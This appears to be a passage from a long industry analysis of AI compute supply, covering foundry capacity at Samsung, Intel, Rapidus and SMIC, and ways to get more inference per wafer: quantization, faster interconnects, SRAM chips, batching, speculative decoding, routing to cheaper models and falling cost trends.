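In April, Tom's Hardware put the yield of Samsung's 2 nm process near 55%, while SamMobile (2026) put it at nearly 60%, compared with 70–80% at TSMC. These press estimates probably describe phone chips, which were Samsung's main 2 nm product. The gap would be wider for a large accelerator. In the simplest model of random defects, a die four times as large works only if four small dies in the same place would all have worked. A yield of 60% then becomes 13%, and 75% becomes 32%, so Samsung's yield goes from a fifth below TSMC's to more than half below it. Designers reduce this problem by adding spare circuits that can replace faulty ones, but smaller dies still suit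 Samsung better.

Samsung's work for Google fits this pattern. Samsung would make the future TPU's input/output die, which moves data in and out of the package, while TSMC would continue to make the part that does the computing, according to TechNews' *消息指台積電持續生產 Google TPU 邏輯核心，三星 2 奈米則代工元件* (2026).

The Taylor fab may also have little room for new customers. In September, TrendForce's *Samsung Taylor Fab Reportedly Fully Booked for 2nm by Tesla, Broadcom, Arm* (2026) cited a Korean newspaper's report that customers had booked all of the fab's initial capacity. SemiWiki reports that Tesla's original contract covered about 16,000 wafers a month and that Tesla was in talks for about 40,000. The larger figure would be 80% of the planned capacity. Samsung doesn't expect a second Taylor fab to start mass production until 2030.

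The Broadcom deal may not change this, despite its reported value of more than $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year (Fortune, 2026). At the reported price of about $20,000 for a Samsung 2 nm wafer, $40 billion would buy 2 million wafers a year, more than three times Taylor's planned output. Samsung can't make that many in the next few years. The deal also covers memory, which may account for a good part of the money. In October, *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) still described Broadcom's 2 nm orders as "potential" and dependent on how well Taylor performed.

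Electrek (2026) reports that yield problems with Samsung's 2 nm process delayed Tesla's AI6 chip by about six months. Tesla also plans to have AI5 made on 2 nm at Taylor, so the same problems could delay AI5 too.

Still, Samsung can help without making large accelerators. If Amazon's server processors move there, TSMC can make AI chips on the wafers they would have used. Samsung also makes the base dies of its HBM4 on its 4 nm process, so those dies don't use TSMC's wafers. Nvidia's Groq 3 is already a working alternative, and The Korea Times (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed in March that Samsung was manufacturing it.

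#### Intel's first outside customers

On November 18, 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had signed its first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process in production. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customer, which Tan did not name, will use an improved version called 18A-P. Intel had been making small trial batches on 18A-P since June. Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, had said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel did not explain why that deal didn't count as the first.

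18A's yield had reached 70% by then, according to Shilov's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (2026). That is respectable, but the figure probably refers to Intel's own processors, whose dies are much smaller than an accelerator's. Capacity looks like the harder problem. Intel canceled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity (James, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, 2026). A customer that starts designing for 18A-P in late 2026 is unlikely to get large numbers of chips before 2028. Intel also plans to start high-volume production on its next process, 14A, in 2028 (Shilov, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*, 2026).

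Intel can probably help sooner by packaging dies that TSMC has made. Microsoft is the first company to commit publicly to Intel's EMIB packaging. In March, Chiam and colleagues said that Google and Amazon were also adopting it to different degrees for their accelerators. Using Intel's packaging relieves the packaging shortage but adds no logic wafers.

Intel is also a large customer of TSMC, and its recent Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors use N3. As Intel replaces them with processors made in its own fabs, TSMC can use the N3 wafers for AI without accelerator designers having to change anything. By 2027, though, the shift to an 86% AI share probably already includes these wafers.

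Patel guessed that if the world lost Taiwan's fabs, Intel and Samsung could together supply 10 or perhaps 20 gigawatts of chips a year by the end of the decade. The lithography machines in ASML's plan could support 129 gigawatts in 2030 if AI used 60% of them. On those figures, the two companies would supply roughly 8–16% of the total, which would be useful but would leave AI companies heavily dependent on TSMC.

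#### Rapidus and Terafab

Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese foundry, aims to start mass production of 2 nm chips in 2027. It has made trial chips but has never run a fab at high volume, and its target date doesn't commit it to a particular number of wafers. It would therefore be unwise to count on Rapidus for a meaningful number of accelerators before the end of the decade.

The same caution applies to Terafab, which TSMC had not agreed to join by October 2026. Musk's firm commitment is Tesla's contract with Samsung, and the wafers for that contract are already included in the 50,000 a month at Samsung's Taylor fab.

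### China

Huawei designs China's best-known AI accelerators, the Ascend series, and the foundry SMIC makes them on a process roughly comparable to N7. Patel doesn't think design holds Huawei back. He says it launched a 7 nm AI chip before Google and Nvidia did, and that with access to a 3 nm process it might make a better accelerator than Rubin.

SMIC's manufacturing is limited because ASML can't sell EUV machines to China. SMIC has to print fine patterns with deep-ultraviolet machines instead, exposing some layers several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and risks misaligning the pattern slightly, which lowers the yield. SMIC can make 7 nm chips this way, but smaller features are slower and more expensive to make.

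China still depends on ASML for the older deep-ultraviolet machines as well. All of its 7 nm and 14 nm capacity used ASML's machines when Patel spoke in March. He is confident that China will be able to make its own by 2030, and guesses that it could build about 100 a year, though he calls that number a shot in the dark. EUV will take longer, because after ASML had a machine working in the laboratory, it needed another five to seven years to reach mass production.

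The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a further limit. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, which left Huawei dependent on existing stocks and on Chinese suppliers with much less experience of making it. A shortage of HBM could therefore keep the number of accelerators from doubling even if SMIC doubled its output of Ascend dies.

Public figures for Huawei's output are old and uncertain. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026.

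Even if Huawei met that plan, it would add little to the world's AI computing power. TSMC's N3 wafers for AI in 2026 were enough for about 7.6 million Rubin GPUs, and 600,000 chips would be 8% of that number. But a 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while Patel's figure for Rubin is roughly 5,000 trillion. Huawei's chips would therefore provide a little over 1% of the computing power of those Rubin GPUs. Including Blackwell would make the share smaller, and including other Chinese designers would make it somewhat larger.

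These chips matter more inside China, where companies can't freely buy Nvidia's best products. They also reduce Chinese demand for chips made by TSMC, which leaves a few more for everyone else. Patel thinks China could catch up in chipmaking and then produce more than its rivals if AI develops slowly enough for the race to last until about 2035.

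## The case for chips that do more inference per wafer

Older lines and rival foundries supply more wafers, while chip designers can get more tokens out of each one. How much designers can gain depends on what slows a chip down when it runs a model.

### Arithmetic limits reading, memory limits writing

A model handles each request in two phases, prefill and decode, which *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes in detail. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, so it fetches the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory once and does a lot of arithmetic with them. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it has to fetch weights again, along with the cache, a store of intermediate results for the conversation so far.

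Take an invented chip, loosely modeled on Rubin, with 288 GB of HBM that delivers 20 terabytes a second. It runs a model with 200 billion weights of 4 bits each, or 100 GB, and each user's cache takes up 1 GB. For a single user, the chip fetches 101 GB per token and can write 198 tokens a second. If it serves a batch of 100 users together, it fetches the weights once for all of them:

- 100 GB of weights + 100 × 1 GB of cache = 200 GB per step
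- 20,000 GB a second ÷ 200 GB = 100 steps a second
- 100 steps × 100 users = 10,000 tokens a second

Each user's answer takes twice as long, but the chip's total output is 50 times as high. The memory fills up at 188 users, who each get 69 tokens a second, or 13,000 in total.

The chip has plenty of arithmetic capacity to spare while it writes. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so writing 10,000 tokens a second takes 4,000 trillion operations a second. If the chip can do 20,000 trillion a second, four fifths of that capacity is idle. Reading a 10,000-token prompt takes the same number of operations but only one fetch of the weights, so the arithmetic takes 0.2 seconds and the fetch 0.005 seconds. Doubling the chip's arithmetic capacity would therefore almost double its reading speed without speeding up writing.

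Ordinary DRAM can't easily replace HBM when a model is generating output. Patel explains that memory connects to a chip along its edges, where space is limited. One HBM4 stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second through 11 to 13 mm of edge, while ordinary DRAM in the same space delivers 0.06 to 0.13 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM gets more bits from each memory wafer, but the chip would receive them 20 to 40 times more slowly.

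When GPUs serve one user, they generate text much more slowly than their memory speed would allow. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates that a server with eight Blackwell GPUs could in theory generate 3,047 tokens a second with the Chinese model GLM-5. The fastest GPU result with conventional software was 256 tokens a second. The GPU has to start and coordinate thousands of small programs, and the delays add up. Memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each GPU generation, but the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved.

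Generating tokens faster for each user takes more silicon per token. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a GPU's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. A figure for tokens per wafer is therefore of little use without the speed per user.

### Getting more from the same silicon

Storing each weight in fewer bits helps with both phases. With 8-bit weights, the model in the example would fill 200 GB and leave room for 88 users instead of 188, each still getting 69 tokens a second. Going from 8 bits to 4 therefore more than doubles a full chip's output.

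*Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes a Rubin mode that compresses weights further. Each weight is stored as a 3-bit number that points to one of eight values in a small table. Each block of 512 weights shares a table, which brings the total to 3.125 bits per weight. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, would shrink from about 1,490 GB to 1,090 GB and fit on four Rubins instead of six. The multiplication still uses 8-bit numbers, so this mode helps with writing output more than with reading the prompt.

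Using fewer bits can make a model less accurate. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly higher at 8 bits than at 4, but the test was too easy to reveal much. Further reductions also save less. Going from 16 bits to 4 removes three quarters of the data, while going from 4 to 3 removes only a quarter of what remains.

Faster links between chips also reduce memory traffic, because they let more GPUs share one copy of a model's weights. DeepSeek R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights are divided into blocks called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. If 32 GPUs share one copy of its 670 billion weights, each GPU fetches about 21 billion, compared with about 84 billion per GPU, or 3,350 billion in total, if five groups of eight GPUs each keep their own copy.

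GPUs that share a copy this widely must exchange data constantly, and they can do so about ten times faster inside Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack than over the network outside it. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GPU in such a rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a Blackwell GPU in an eight-GPU server. At 130 tokens a second the advantage nearly vanished, because the batches were small enough for eight GPUs to handle. However, in May 2026 SemiAnalysis measured a gain of up to 4.4 times at 125 tokens a second, using different settings and newer software. Both systems use the same kind of GPU, so the gain per wafer is nearly as large as the gain per GPU, reduced only by the silicon in the rack's switches.

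Nvidia plans to extend the fast links across several racks with Rubin Ultra and its successor, Feynman, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) in *Nvidia*. This should help most with very large models and big batches.

Operators can also use separate groups of GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers. When one GPU does both, each new prompt interrupts the answers it is writing. Separate groups avoid these interruptions, and operators can tune each group for its own task.

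The next step is to build separate chips for reading prompts and writing responses. In September 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a single-die chip for reading prompts. It favors arithmetic over memory bandwidth, so it can use graphics memory instead of HBM (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025, *Another Giant Leap*). But StorageReview saw little in Rubin CPX that the ordinary Rubin GPU didn't already offer, and in March 2026 Nvidia presented a chip for writing responses instead.

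### Keeping the model on the chip

That chip, Groq 3, came from Nvidia's $20 billion deal with the startup Groq. It stores weights in SRAM, memory made of transistors on the die. SRAM is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon per bit. According to Counterpoint Research, Groq 3 has a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second, about seven times Rubin's, but a capacity of only 0.5 GB. Cerebras, another chip company, makes a single chip out of a whole wafer and fills much of it with SRAM.

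Here is what one wafer provides in each case, counting 20 Rubins per wafer and only their own dies:

| | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Rubin GPUs, with HBM | About 400 terabytes a second | 5,760 GB |
| One Cerebras WSE-3 | 21,000 terabytes a second | 44 GB |

Cerebras gets about 50 times as much memory bandwidth from a wafer as Rubin does, but less than 1% of the memory capacity. Holding Kimi K3 at 4.25 bits per weight would take 34 Cerebras wafers or six Rubins, which together use less than a third of a wafer. Each user's cache needs memory too. On-chip memory therefore works well for answering a few users very quickly, but poorly for serving a huge model to many users from few wafers.

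More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Groq's earlier design, that its small memory meant large installations produced too few tokens per watt to be practical. Nvidia addresses this by pairing a rack of 256 Groq chips with a rack of Rubin chips. The Rubin chips process the prompt and handle the part of generation that uses the cache, while the Groq chips run the experts.

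ServeTheHome (2026) points out that because Samsung makes Groq 3, Nvidia doesn't have to use any of its TSMC wafers for the chip. Groq 3 also needs no HBM. Amazon's cloud business is trying to divide the work similarly, using its own Trainium3 chips to process prompts and Cerebras systems to generate responses, according to Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*.

Cerebras has also shown that a designer can get more from an unchanged wafer. Its CS-4 system, announced in August 2026, uses the same 5 nm chip as the CS-3 but doubles each user's speed at about the same cost. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) attributes this to a higher clock speed, more power per wafer and denser racks.

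The designs differ in how much HBM they need to produce the same number of tokens:

| Design change | HBM needed per token |
|---|---|
| Fewer bits per weight | Less |
| Faster links, so that more GPUs share one copy of the model | Less |
| Separate groups of the same GPUs for reading and writing | Somewhat less, if the GPUs spend less time waiting |
| Reading chips with graphics memory | Less, as they use none |
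| On-chip memory | Less, as these chips use none, though GPUs beside them still do |

A GPU with more HBM can still use less of it per token. GB300, an improved version of the GB200 Blackwell system, has 50% more HBM. In May 2026, its throughput on a DeepSeek model was up to 2.83 times that of GB200, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. At 2.83 times the throughput, GB300 needed only about half as much HBM per token as GB200.

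### Gains from Hopper to Blackwell

Comparing Hopper with Blackwell is a good test of how much chip design matters, because TSMC makes both on the same family of processes. But a Blackwell GPU has two large dies to Hopper's one, so the gain in inference per wafer is about half the gain per GPU.

| Source | Speed per user, in tokens a second | Gain per GPU | Gain per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, MLPerf test of DeepSeek R1 | No minimum | 4.7 times | 2.3 times |
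| Patel, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 | 100 | About 20 times | About 10 times |
| Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 | 75 | Up to 55 times | Up to 27 times |
| Patel and colleagues, with 4-bit weights on Blackwell only | 116 | Up to 100 times | Up to 50 times |

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks from an industry consortium, but the Hopper result in the first row is unverified. The largest numbers come from speeds that Hopper can barely reach, where its output drops sharply, so they reflect Hopper's weakness at those speeds more than the tokens a wafer can add.

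Most providers of DeepSeek R1 ran it much more slowly, at around 35 tokens a second. Patel and colleagues found that at 40 tokens a second, Blackwell produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper. A Blackwell GPU costs more per hour than a Hopper, so the gain per GPU must be higher than 9.7 times. The gain per die must be at least five times, even though the manufacturing process hardly changed.

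### Gains from Blackwell to Rubin

Rubin also has two large dies, but TSMC makes them on N3. In July 2026 Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with Blackwell, using early Rubin results from the cloud company CoreWeave that they had not verified. Per megawatt, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens as Blackwell at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as many at 200. CoreWeave's headline figure was 10 times as many, but it compared Rubin with Blackwell running 2025 software.

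When wafers are scarce, the gain should be measured per GPU rather than per megawatt, because a Rubin GPU uses more power than a Blackwell. The gain per GPU can be estimated from the same analysis. At speeds up to 100 tokens a second, GB200's tokens cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's. A Rubin GPU cost $3.57 an hour to own and run, against $1.84 for a GB200 GPU, so it must have produced 1.5 × 3.57 ÷ 1.84 = 2.9 times as many tokens. At 200 tokens a second, GB200's tokens cost three times as much, so a Rubin GPU must have produced 5.8 times as many.

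Later tests gave a wide range of results:

- In September, Rubin had up to 3.7 times GB300's throughput, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*.
- In October, vLLM (2026), an open-source project whose software runs models, reported 7.8 times GB200's throughput per GPU for AI agents.
- In August, Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, gave Nvidia's own highest figure, 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt for agents.

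In November NVIDIA (2026) published a provisional result in which Rubin delivered more than 10 times GB300's throughput per kilowatt, running Kimi K3 at a minimum of 50 tokens a second. Throughput per GPU was 28 times as high, with 32 Rubins producing 41,414 tokens a second (1,294 each) and 48 GB300s producing 2,210 (46 each). But the GB300 system was handling only 48 requests at once, one per GPU, while the Rubin system was handling 1,024. Blackwell was again close to its limit, so three to six times is a safer estimate for ordinary use.

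Dean's forecast covered only raw arithmetic performance. He expected Rubin to have 6 times the H100's performance on 2.4 times the silicon, or 2.5 times as much per unit of area. Measured inference performance has improved far more. Gains per die of at least fivefold from Hopper to Blackwell and about threefold from Blackwell to Rubin would make a 15-fold gain overall. Most of the difference must come from fewer bits per number, faster links, larger memory and better software. In training, where these changes help less, Rubin's gain was at most twofold, according to Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026).

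### How many AI workers specialized chips could run

Dean also estimated how many copies of a model a leading AI company could run as researchers in 2027. His summary gives about a million copies by the end of the year, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. His detailed table gives lower figures, rising during the year from 300,000 copies writing 230 tokens a second each to 600,000 writing 430. The summary's year-end total, in words per second, is about 2.6 times the table's.

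The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The company designs its own inference chip on N3, with as much silicon as 60 H100s, 17.8 terabytes of HBM and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second.
- It uses 6% of its computing power for this work, equivalent to 4,000 of these chips at the start of 2027 and 10,000 at the end.
- The model starts with 10 trillion weights and shrinks to 2 trillion while becoming far more capable.
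- Each copy keeps an average of 20,000 tokens in its cache.

The figures for early 2027 follow if four chips share each copy of the weights and serve 300 workers. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 5 terabytes, and 300 caches of 25 GB take up another 7.5 terabytes. The chips read all 12.5 terabytes to generate one token for each worker. Together they can read 2,880 terabytes a second, so each worker gets about 230 tokens a second.

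The assumed cache now looks too small. In the agent benchmark that SemiAnalysis was preparing in August 2026, the median input was 140,000 tokens. Caches for inputs of that length would be seven times as large as assumed, and the same 300,000 workers would each write only 50 tokens a second. Dean's 25 GB figure already includes about tenfold compression of the cache, though newer models may compress it further.

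At about 40 working dies per wafer, 4,000 of these chips would need roughly 6,000 wafers, about one day of N3 production in mid-2026. Their HBM would be a bigger demand, since it would be enough for nearly 250,000 Rubins, while the same logic dies would make only 120,000. A chip like this gets more inference from a logic wafer partly by using twice as much memory per wafer as Rubin does.

Dean expected such chips because OpenAI had hired designers from Google's TPU team. OpenAI later developed its own chip, Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* (2026) lists a headline calling it "Better Than Nvidia Blackwell".

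### From design to volume

Rubin shows how long the last part of the process takes. CoreWeave tested an engineering sample in July 2026, vLLM's software supported the chip by October, and Patel expected shipments to begin in 2026 but reach millions a year only in 2027. Patel and colleagues expected a similar gap for AMD's first comparable rack, with samples and small numbers in the second half of 2026 and the first tokens from mass-produced racks by the second quarter of 2027. They attributed the later date to manufacturing delays.

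Like a new N7 accelerator, a chip whose design starts at the end of 2026 will probably not ship before the second half of 2028. Large volumes would follow in 2029. Nvidia unveiled Groq 3 only three months after the deal, but most of the development had probably happened before then, according to Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026).

New chips also take time to reach full speed. Engineers had to rewrite their core programs for Blackwell because it could not run the ones written for Hopper. Rubin can run Blackwell's programs, which should shorten the delay, but Ibarra and colleagues expect Feynman to need another large rewrite.

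Relying on new designs doesn't always mean relying on the scarcest processes. Blackwell, GB300 and CS-4 achieved their gains without a new process, and Groq 3 doesn't use TSMC. Rubin's gains do depend partly on a new process. Dean attributed a factor of 1.7 in its arithmetic to the move to N3, so the same design on Blackwell's process would do about 40% less arithmetic.

Another objection is that the installed stock takes years to replace. That matters less than it seems, because new chips add to the old ones. Suppose the stock contains two years' worth of wafers, wafer output stays constant, and a new design produces three times as many tokens per wafer. It gets half of the first year's wafers and all of them after that. If one year's wafers on the old design produce one unit of tokens, the totals are:

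| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design only | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| New design phased in | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The new design adds a third to total output after one year and doubles it after three, even though every old chip is still running.

Buyers of specialized chips also risk ordering the wrong mix. An operator can switch GPUs between reading, ordinary writing and fast writing within hours. SemiAnalysis argues that with dedicated chips, the customer sets the mix when ordering, and that changing it can take months of rebuilding racks. If demand for very fast answers is lower than expected, the specialized chips sit idle. New software has also begun to give ordinary GPUs some of the same speed.

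Customers are taking that risk on a limited scale so far. OpenAI has committed to 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems, which SemiAnalysis says Cerebras must have ready by 2028. That is about 3% of the 22 gigawatts of AI chips that N3 could supply in 2026 alone.

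## The case for models and software that need less computing

Better chips take years to arrive, but the accelerators already in data centers can produce more output in the meantime. Companies that run models can serve them more efficiently, and developers can train models that need less computing for the same result.

### Getting more from the same model

The largest saving comes from batching. Serving 100 users together raised the output of the invented Rubin-like chip from 198 tokens a second to 10,000. Large providers all batch already, so the remaining gain comes from keeping batches full. If 100 answers with lengths anywhere from 0 to 1,000 tokens start together, and the chip finishes the longest before it accepts new requests, half the places in the batch are empty on average and the chip produces only 6,700 tokens a second. Software that gives each free place to the next request restores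 the output to 10,000. Fuller batches raise computing per chip in the tokens-per-year calculation, because the chip spends less time waiting for memory.

Storing weights in fewer bits raises the same term, and it works on older chips too. A Hopper GPU has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, but it can fetch 4-bit weights and expand them before multiplying. This speeds up generating answers but not processing prompts.

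Operators can also store and reuse the results of earlier work. An AI agent works in turns, and at each turn the model receives the whole history again plus some new text. *The Harness Effect* (2026) shows that total input therefore grows with the square of the number of turns. If each of 50 turns adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. A chip that has kept its cache from the previous turn needs to process only the new tokens. This lowers the average computing per token, but the cache takes up memory.

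Providers charge about a tenth of the normal input price for stored context. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that stored context made up 90–94% of the tokens in the coding agents it measured, but only 27–38% of the cost at Kimi K3's list prices. Output made up about 3% of the tokens and half the cost. Once an operator stores context well, most further savings have to come from output.

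Speculative decoding makes output faster. A small model guesses the next k tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one, which it replaces with its own token. If all k are right, it adds one more. With the usual checking rule, the text is statistically the same as what the large model would have written alone.

Suppose each guess has a probability a of being right, whatever happened before. The pass always produces one token. It produces a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on up to a^k. The sum is:

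expected tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

For a = 0.8 and k = 4, the result is (1 − 0.33) / 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens. Doubling the number of guesses to eight raises that only to about 4.3.

With speculative decoding, the large model fetches its weights once for every 3.4 tokens but does the arithmetic for five positions. This raises the arithmetic per token by about half, so it helps only if the chip has spare arithmetic capacity. The invented chip used a fifth of its arithmetic capacity with 100 users, so it could check five positions for each of them and write up to 34,000 tokens a second, before counting the time the small model needs. With 188 users the limit is still 34,000, but the chip was already writing 13,000, so the gain shrinks to 2.6 times. A chip already using all its arithmetic capacity would lose about a third of its output by using speculative decoding.

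The July 2026 tests of Rubin indirectly measure the combined effect of such changes. Rubin produced ten times as much output per megawatt as Blackwell with 2025 software, but only two to four times as much in Ibarra and colleagues' comparison. If the two comparisons used similar models and speeds, newer software alone had multiplied the output of the same Blackwell GPUs by 2.5 to 5.

### Models that do less work

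Mixture-of-experts models need much less arithmetic per token than their size suggests. *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* describes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super 120B-A12B, which has 120 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them per token. At two operations per weight, a token takes 24 billion operations instead of 240 billion, though the chips still have to store all 120 billion weights.

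*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of running open models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in advanced science. Mixture-of-experts models gave the best value at medium and high scores, while models that use all their weights were cheaper at the lowest scores. The mixture-of-experts models were also often newer, so their design explains only part of the difference.

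Developers can also make the whole model smaller. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate solutions generated by a large one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and that they do better on benchmarks than in other work.

Finally, reasoning models can use less computing by shortening the long working text they produce before they answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that this text accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of running them. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, the share rose from 76.7% to 85.5% when the reasoning effort went from high to the next setting. If the rest of the cost stayed the same, the total rose by about 60%. The study also found that extra effort often added little accuracy.

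Reasoning is still worth the extra computing on many tasks. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen-4B, with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1%, but it also raised the average number of tokens from 1,943 to 8,728. That is 4.5 times as many tokens per problem and about three times as many per correct answer. Developers therefore try to remove only the parts of the reasoning that don't help.

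### Price, computing per token and computing per task

A lower price, less computing per token and less computing per finished task are three different things, and they can move in opposite directions. The tokens-per-year calculation covers only the second. The number of finished tasks also depends on how many tokens each one takes:

tasks per year = tokens per year ÷ tokens per task

*OckBench* (2025), a test of how efficiently models reason, includes a striking case. It compares two models from the same Chinese family, one small and one large. The operations in this table assume two per weight used:

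| | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token | 9 billion | 17 billion |
| Tokens per problem | 116,200 | 26,200 |
| Operations per problem | 2,100 trillion | 890 trillion |
| Accuracy | 21.5% | 67.5% |
| Operations per correct answer | 9,700 trillion | 1,300 trillion |

The small model needs about half as much computing per token as the large one but seven times as much per correct answer, because it writes very long attempts at problems it can't solve. But the large model needs 44 times as much memory for its weights, which matters while memory is scarce.

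Price can also understate savings in computing. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 used 5 million in December, according to Epoch AI. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was nearly three times as expensive. Some of that higher price may reflect more computing per token and some a higher profit margin, but outsiders can't tell how much is due to each.

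Agents have greatly increased the number of tokens used per task. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), an agent's coding task takes about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round coding chat and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. Most of these tokens are stored context. If 6–10% are new, as in the measurements at Kimi K3's prices, the agent still has roughly 70 to 120 times as many tokens to process as the chat. Not all of the extra processing is waste, because the agent does a bigger job, but the study found that using more tokens did not make agents more likely to succeed.

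### Sending work to a cheaper model

An operator can lower the average computing per token by giving easy tasks to a small model and the rest to a large one. The saving is smaller than the share of tasks that are easy, because hard tasks use most of the tokens. *GIM* (2026), a set of reasoning tests, found that token use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty. If half of all tasks are easy but account for a tenth of the computing, moving them to the small model saves at most that tenth.

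Amazon's Ergo shows what a cheap model could do by the end of 2026. Amazon released Ergo on December 1 and tested it on programming tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training (Amazon, 2026). Ergo passed 65.4% of them, compared with 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 55.3% for GPT-5.5, a leading model of the previous generation.

An Ergo task cost $1.41 on average. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that this is a tenth of the cost with Opus, which implies about $14 for Opus. The article recommends comparing the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review. Each passed task costs $2.16 with Ergo and about $16.50 with Opus, so Ergo's cost advantage shrinks from ten times to nearly eight. Ergo also fails 20 more tasks per hundred than Opus, so Opus is cheaper overall if finding and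 repairing a failure costs more than about $64.

A company with reliable automatic tests could try Ergo first and use Opus only for the tasks Ergo fails. On these figures, that would cost $1.41 + 34.6% × $14.10 = $6.29 per task, less than half the cost of using Opus for every task, and it should solve at least as many tasks. The real saving would be smaller, because the failed tasks are likely to be harder than average and take Opus longer.

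There is little evidence outside Amazon's own tests. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Bien ran an agent that prepares podcast pages, once with Ergo and once with Opus. Opus cost $1.04, three to five times as much as Ergo's $0.21 to $0.35. Ergo produced 23% more output tokens but found only 20 verified links, compared with 32 for Opus, and Bien thought Opus's better work justified its price.

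This doesn't show that Ergo needs only a tenth as many chips as Opus. Amazon designs some of the chips that run Ergo and sets its own price, while Opus's price includes whatever margin Anthropic earns. Ergo's list prices per token are only a quarter of Opus's for input and about a seventh for output, so it must also have used fewer tokens or more stored context on Amazon's tasks.

### How fast costs have fallen

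*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

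Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest available price per token, so their estimate accounts for longer reasoning. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. Their result for programming rests on 13 data points and is so uncertain that it is consistent with no progress.

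They also estimated how much of the fall came from better algorithms. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The cost of a given score on open models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Dividing that by 1.43, the yearly improvement in computing per dollar, leaves a little over three, with a 90% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 8. Using the newer hardware figure of 1.49 from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives nearly the same answer. The remainder also includes better serving software and any fall in the hosts' margins, so it is only a rough guide to computing per task.

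Prices across the whole market fell much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with a measure of each model's capability. It finds that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though other reasonable methods give 29% to 59%. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

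| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same for open models, without hardware gains | About 3-fold |
| Du | Price per token, economy and mid-tier models | 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability | 1.7-fold |

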